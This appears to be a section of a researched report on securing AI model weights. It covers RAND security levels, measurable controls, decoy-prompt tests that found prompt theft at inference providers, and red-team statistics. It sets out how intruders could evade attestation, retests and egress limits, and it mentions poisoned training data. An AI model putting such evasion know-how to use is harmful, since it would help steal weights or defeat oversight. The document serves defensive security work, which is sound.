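No public outside audit has placed a leading AI company on RAND's scale, so the available estimates are rough. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading American company that is at about SL2 in early 2026 and working toward SL3. Because the company is invented and its security level is the forecasters' judgment, the forecast is weak evidence about any real company.

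Anthropic says its program is not designed to stop states with novel attack methods, so the program can't meet SL4, which is meant to stop many state operations. It also doesn't fully match SL3, because RAND includes insiders at that level and Anthropic excludes some of the most dangerous ones. Anthropic seems to be aiming for something close to SL3, with a gap for trusted insiders. It is harder to say whether it has reached that level in practice.

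The highest security level still seems to be some years away, since even the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Companies may have stronger defenses than they disclose, since they have good reasons to keep some secret. They may also overestimate their security if nobody has seriously tried to break in.

### What experts would do first

The expert survey *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranked projects that could improve AI security. Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior people in AI, security and government, then held a workshop where 14 participants scored the most promising projects for importance. Seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be. The team also ranked the projects for cost-effectiveness, based on their importance, their difficulty and how much work was already under way.

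| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states | A public collection of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding security tests |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | A risk framework for AI agents |
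| 5 | Research on writing more secure code with AI | Studying how AI could attack the systems that host it |

Confidential computing is not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which fits the evidence that it is valuable but hard to adopt. Methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. For cost-effectiveness, technical security standards ranked seventh and government-supported background checks ranked tenth. Neither top ten includes a catalogue of weights or firmware checks as a separate project, possibly because operators can start on both without waiting for new research or policy. Their absence therefore isn't good evidence that the experts considered them unimportant.

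Only 14 people scored importance, so the exact order means little. A two-point change in one person's score would have moved a project's average by about 0.14, which could be enough to swap two neighboring projects. Workshop participants decided the rankings, but individual specialists wrote the detailed recommendations, partly from their own experience.

Some of the researchers declare that they could profit from the results. Gekker and two coauthors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies, and two of the three own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The project ranked second for cost-effectiveness, which covers specifications for demanding security tests, is close to what Irregular sells. Another coauthor helped found Watertight AI, which makes software for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers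 check for bias from these interests, which should reduce the problem, but reviewers can't easily tell whether different participants would have produced a different list.

The same small group of experts worked on several of the main documents in this field. Two of Gekker's coauthors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, helped write the 2024 RAND report that defined the security levels. Gekker and two other coauthors are listed as contributors to the SL5 draft. These experts know the subject unusually well, and a new field can be expected to rely on few people. But when the RAND report, the SL5 draft and the expert ranking all recommend the same control, those recommendations are not three independent opinions.

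## How can an operator measure whether the controls work?

Most security guidance for AI lists actions without setting numbers. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes "regular monitoring and auditing" of how people and programs use a model, but doesn't define "regular". NIST's SP 800-53 has blanks where each organization enters its own frequencies and limits. Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of these for SL5, and their most testable numbers come from US government rules for protected rooms. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Shielding around the racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. An operator can test both requirements with a stopwatch and the right radio equipment. Operators need equally testable numbers for weights, accelerators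 and accounts.

### Ten measures

Each measure below is the numerator divided by the denominator. The targets are illustrations and do not come from any published standard.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Test interval | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued copies | Discovered copies with a catalogue entry | All copies that two scans found | Storage scans, catalogue | Monthly | 99% |
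| Overdue copies deleted | Copies that a search confirms are gone | All copies past their retention date | Catalogue, storage and backup searches | Monthly | 99% |
| Altered models refused | Altered test models that servers refused to load | All altered test models tried | Test log | Weekly | 100% |
| Recent attestation | Accelerators that passed in the last 24 hours | All installed accelerators | Verifier, hardware records | Daily | 99.9% |
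| Fast quarantine | Devices out of service within five minutes of failing | All devices that failed attestation | Verifier, job-assignment software | Daily | 99% |
| Approved settings | Servers and switches that match their baseline | All installed servers and switches | Configuration comparison, hardware records | Daily | 99% |
| Two approvals | Weight reads covered by a current request with two approvals | All weight reads | Storage read logs, approval records | Daily | 100% |
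| Fast revocation | Accounts with no working access 15 minutes after the decision to revoke | All accounts revoked | Personnel records, test logins | Monthly | 100% |
| Decoy alarms answered | Decoys that testers opened and staff investigated within an hour | All decoys that testers opened | Test log, alarm records | Monthly | 95% |
| Data lost in an exfiltration test | Gigabytes that reached a machine outside | Gigabytes that testers tried to send | Records of the outside machine | Quarterly | Under 1% |

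The numerator and denominator should come from different records where possible. For attestation, the denominator should come from purchase and installation records, because an accelerator that has never sent a report may be missing from the verifier's records. An operator who counted only the accelerators in the verifier's records could get a perfect score even if others had never sent a report.

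A high percentage can also hide a serious problem. If 99.9% of 100,000 accelerators passed attestation in the last day, 100 did not. Restarts and network faults are the likely cause if it is a different 100 each day, but if the same 100 go a month without passing, an intruder may be keeping them from reporting. The operator should also list the devices that have gone longest without passing.

Some measures involve so few events that a percentage means little. If four people leave in a month, the time taken by the slowest revocation is more useful. Operators should measure that time from when a manager decides to end someone's access, because a request might wait two days before anyone acts on it. Testers should also try sessions that were already open, since disabling a password doesn't always end them.

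### Estimating the copies nobody found

The share of discovered copies that the catalogue lists does not account for copies that every scan missed. An operator can estimate how many were missed with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one scan finds 200 copies of Larch and an independent scan finds 180, with 150 copies in both. The second scan found 150 of the first scan's 200, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the copies that exist, the total is 180 divided by 0.75:

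total ≈ 200 × 180 / 150 = 240

The two scans found 230 different copies (200 + 180 − 150), and both probably missed about ten others. If the catalogue lists 210 copies that still exist, it covers 87.5% of the estimated 240. Chance could easily move the estimated total by about eight in either direction, which would put the coverage between 85% and 91%.

The estimate can be much further off if both scans miss the same places. Suppose another 60 uncatalogued copies are in encrypted backups that neither scan can read. The scans would still find 200 and 180 copies, with 150 in common, and the estimate would still be 240. But the true total would be 300, and the catalogue would cover only 70% of them. A milder form of this problem is almost unavoidable, because any scanner finds large files in common formats more easily than small or disguised ones.

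The estimate can also be too high. If the second scan mostly covered a different site, the two scans might have only 60 copies in common. The formula would then give 600, and the operator would waste weeks looking for hundreds of copies that don't exist.

It helps to use two methods that fail for different reasons, such as searching the disks and reviewing the storage system's read logs. The operator can also ask someone outside the catalogue team to hide 20 harmless files that look like model weights, including some in old snapshots and encrypted archives. If the scans find 14 of them, the operator can learn from the six missed files where to improve the search.

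### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose an operator attests 100,000 accelerators every day, and 0.1% of the results are spurious mismatches:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day

If there were 100 false alarms a day and each took 15 minutes to investigate, staff would spend 25 hours a day on them. The alarms would affect nearly 100 eight-accelerator servers, leaving almost 800 accelerators idle until someone cleared them. If an attacker tampered with one accelerator a year, staff would see about 36,500 false alarms for each real one, and they would probably start clearing alarms without investigating.

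Automatic retests remove most of this work. The verifier quarantines the server, sends a new random number and checks again, perhaps after a restart. Many spurious failures have temporary causes, such as a reference file that didn't download. If 90% of the devices pass the second time, staff have ten cases a day to investigate and most of the servers are idle for only a few minutes.

An intruder could exploit the retest by restoring the approved firmware just before it. The operator should therefore keep both reports and have a person review any device that repeatedly fails and then passes. The operator should also treat a wrong firmware digest differently from a failed download. If a report has a valid signature but its digest matches no known version, a person should review the report even if the retest passes.

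Firmware updates can cause far more false alarms than occur on an ordinary day. If 1% of updates fail to install properly, updating all 100,000 accelerators in one night would produce 1,000 alarms by morning, while updating 5,000 a day would produce about 50 a day for 20 days. If the reference file is wrong, every updated accelerator will fail the check. An operator who starts with a batch of 200 will see 200 failures with the same unexpected digest and can stop the update there. Software can group those failures into a single case.

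During the update, the verifier should have a record of which firmware version each server is due to run. If an accelerator still reports the old version a week after its scheduled update, it may have missed the update, or an intruder may be keeping the old firmware to exploit its flaw. A verifier that accepts either version from every server would not detect this until the old version expired.

### Dragos's two million decoy prompts

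Complete records show that the checks ran, but not that they would stop an attacker. To test that, the operator has to simulate an attack or plant a decoy for a real attacker to find. RAND's fake copy of the weights is one such decoy. Decoy passwords and web links, often called canary tokens, are cheaper and can go in many more places.

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a large test of this kind. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos planted decoys in about two million prompts to AI services. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the decoys included unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each decoy appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked and which model and privacy setting it had been sent with.

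*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from inside three inference providers, companies that run models for others, since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, under which the provider is not supposed to store the prompt after answering it.

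In the largest breach, the attacker took every decoy prompt that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. A rule about what to store afterwards could not have protected those prompts.

Dragos also found providers that apparently ignored the setting without any break-in. One unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links from more than half of the decoy prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the full link must have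 had a stored copy.

Automated software can open a link in a prompt without a person reading the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax blamed its security monitoring, which had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. The company turned this off for the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. The explanation may well be true, but the monitoring still stored part of requests that were not supposed to be stored at all.

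OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's connection points for particular models), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter says it is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and will require validation before it restores an endpoint's status. Neither company has named its three providers, so the three OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found breached.

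Together AI disclosed a leak involving a forgotten copy of customer data, much like the copies a catalogue should catch. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts in a private online repository for software testing. An AI coding agent accidentally published a password to the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five decoy credentials.

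Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the providers OpenRouter removed apparently included Phala, which runs models only in confidential-computing hardware. Miller takes the names from a social media post, though OpenRouter does link to an incident report from Phala. If Phala was removed, attested hardware was not enough to keep it on the platform, but the removal alone doesn't show what went wrong.

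Dragos's results are strong evidence that a customer should not rely on an untested data-retention promise. They give only a minimum number of breaches, because a thief who copied prompts without trying the keys would have gone unnoticed. They also cover only prompts, and an attacker who can copy prompts as they enter a provider's systems can't necessarily reach the weights.

A data center operator can use the same method by putting a different decoy password in each backup, configuration file and checkpoint folder. If someone tries one, the operator knows which place the intruder reached. With 200 decoys, even a thief who tries 1% of the passwords they find has an 87% chance of setting off an alarm. Decoy passwords will probably work better than fake weights, since a thief can try a password in a second but needs hours to copy a large file.

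### Trying to steal a fake model

In an exfiltration test, authorized testers try to move harmless data out of the protected systems. They might put a 500 GB file of random numbers on one of Larch's servers and spend a day trying to send it to an outside machine they control. Random numbers are a good substitute for encrypted weights. Testers should never use the real weights, because a successful test would create another copy of them.

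The testers should try every outgoing channel that the egress limit is supposed to cover. At a limit of 1 Mbit/s, no more than about 11 GB can leave in a day, so if 40 GB arrives in a day, some channel is outside the limit. The target of under 1% in the table allows 5 GB, which would take about 11 hours to send at the full rate, so staff would also have to notice and stop the transfer within that time.

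The people who watch for alarms should not know the date of every test. A few managers need to know every date, so that nobody shuts down a service or calls the police over a drill. Announced tests are useful for finding gaps in the network rules, but they are a poor measure of how staff would respond to an unexpected alarm on a Sunday night.

No leading AI company appears to have published the results of such a test. Publishing the exact channels used would help thieves, but a company could safely report how much data it tried to move, how much got out and how long its staff took to react.

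### Red teams and auditors

A red team is a group of hired attackers who look for their own way in. Its findings mean little unless the operator says how strong the team was. Gekker and colleagues call for specifications that match the team to a particular class of attacker and cover the supporting infrastructure as well as the AI system.

An operator can start with RAND's attacker classes, each of which specifies a team size, a length of time and a budget that a test team can match. To imitate an insider, the operator could give one tester a researcher's normal account and see whether they can reach the weights. Test teams should also have the AI agents that real attackers use.

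Even an expensive failure by a red team proves less than it seems to. Suppose ten separate teams try to steal Larch's weights and all fail. If each attempt really had a 26% chance of success, the chance that all ten would fail is:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%

If ten test attacks all fail, that is only fairly good evidence that the success rate is below about one in four. At $1 million each, RAND's upper budget for a cybercrime syndicate, the ten tests would cost $10 million. A team that spends three months failing to get past the login page has not tested the egress limit, so it is often more useful to let a team start partway in, for example with control of one serving machine, and test whether the next layer stops it.

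Outside auditors can check the operator's figures. They should choose the samples themselves and repeat the tests, since a policy document shows only what the operator intended. If 5% of servers had wrong settings, an auditor who compared 59 randomly chosen servers with their baselines would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad server. Auditors and red teams have an incentive to please the companies that hire them, so a model owner or regulator should be able to see the full results, including which systems the operator declared off limits.

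### How targets distort behavior

People who are judged by a number tend to improve the number, sometimes without improving anything else. Suppose the catalogue lists 205 (89%) of the 230 copies found in the scans above. The team then stops scanning researchers' workstations, and the next scans find 190 copies, of which 185 are in the catalogue. The score rises to 97%, although the uncatalogued copies on the workstations are still there.

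The other measures have similar weaknesses. Staff can raise the attestation score by listing troublesome accelerators as retired while they are still running. They can cut false alarms by approving more firmware digests. If every read of the weights needs two approvals, approvers may spend only four seconds on each, so the operator should also check how long they spend and how often they refuse. Approvers who have refused none of the last 2,000 requests may not be reading them.

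The operator can make the scores harder to manipulate by publishing the denominator with each percentage and explaining any sudden fall in it. The people who calculate the scores should not report to the people whose work is scored, and bonuses should not depend on the scores. When staff find 30 uncatalogued copies of model weights, the catalogue's score worsens but the weights are safer, so managers should treat the discovery as good news.

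### Why a perfect score would not stop a state

All ten measures concern known ways of stealing or altering a model. A state could exploit a flaw in genuine firmware that nobody else has discovered, and every accelerator would still pass attestation. It could recruit two approvers, and every weight read would still have two approvals. Thiergart and colleagues warn that states can also extract information from the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, and none of the ten measures would detect this.

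A control can also score 100% when nobody knows how to make it effective. Thiergart and colleagues propose that operators hold all outside data in a separate staging area and use software to screen it for poisoned examples and malicious instructions. People would then review all or a sample of what the software flags. An operator could easily show that it screened every file. But Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so the score would mostly measure how diligently the operator did the screening.

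Testing each control separately can also make the whole system look stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of eight layers. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all eight is about 0.007%. But if one administrator's account can turn off all eight, the attacker needs only that account. The operator should also look for shared weaknesses like this, because testing each layer separately won't reveal them.

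No private red team can imitate 1,000 specialists working for several years with $1 billion. An operator that has held off a red team of ten skilled people for three months should publish that result with the date, the budget and the routes the team was not allowed to try. The result would be reasonable evidence that the controls can resist a criminal group, but only weak evidence that they can resist a state.
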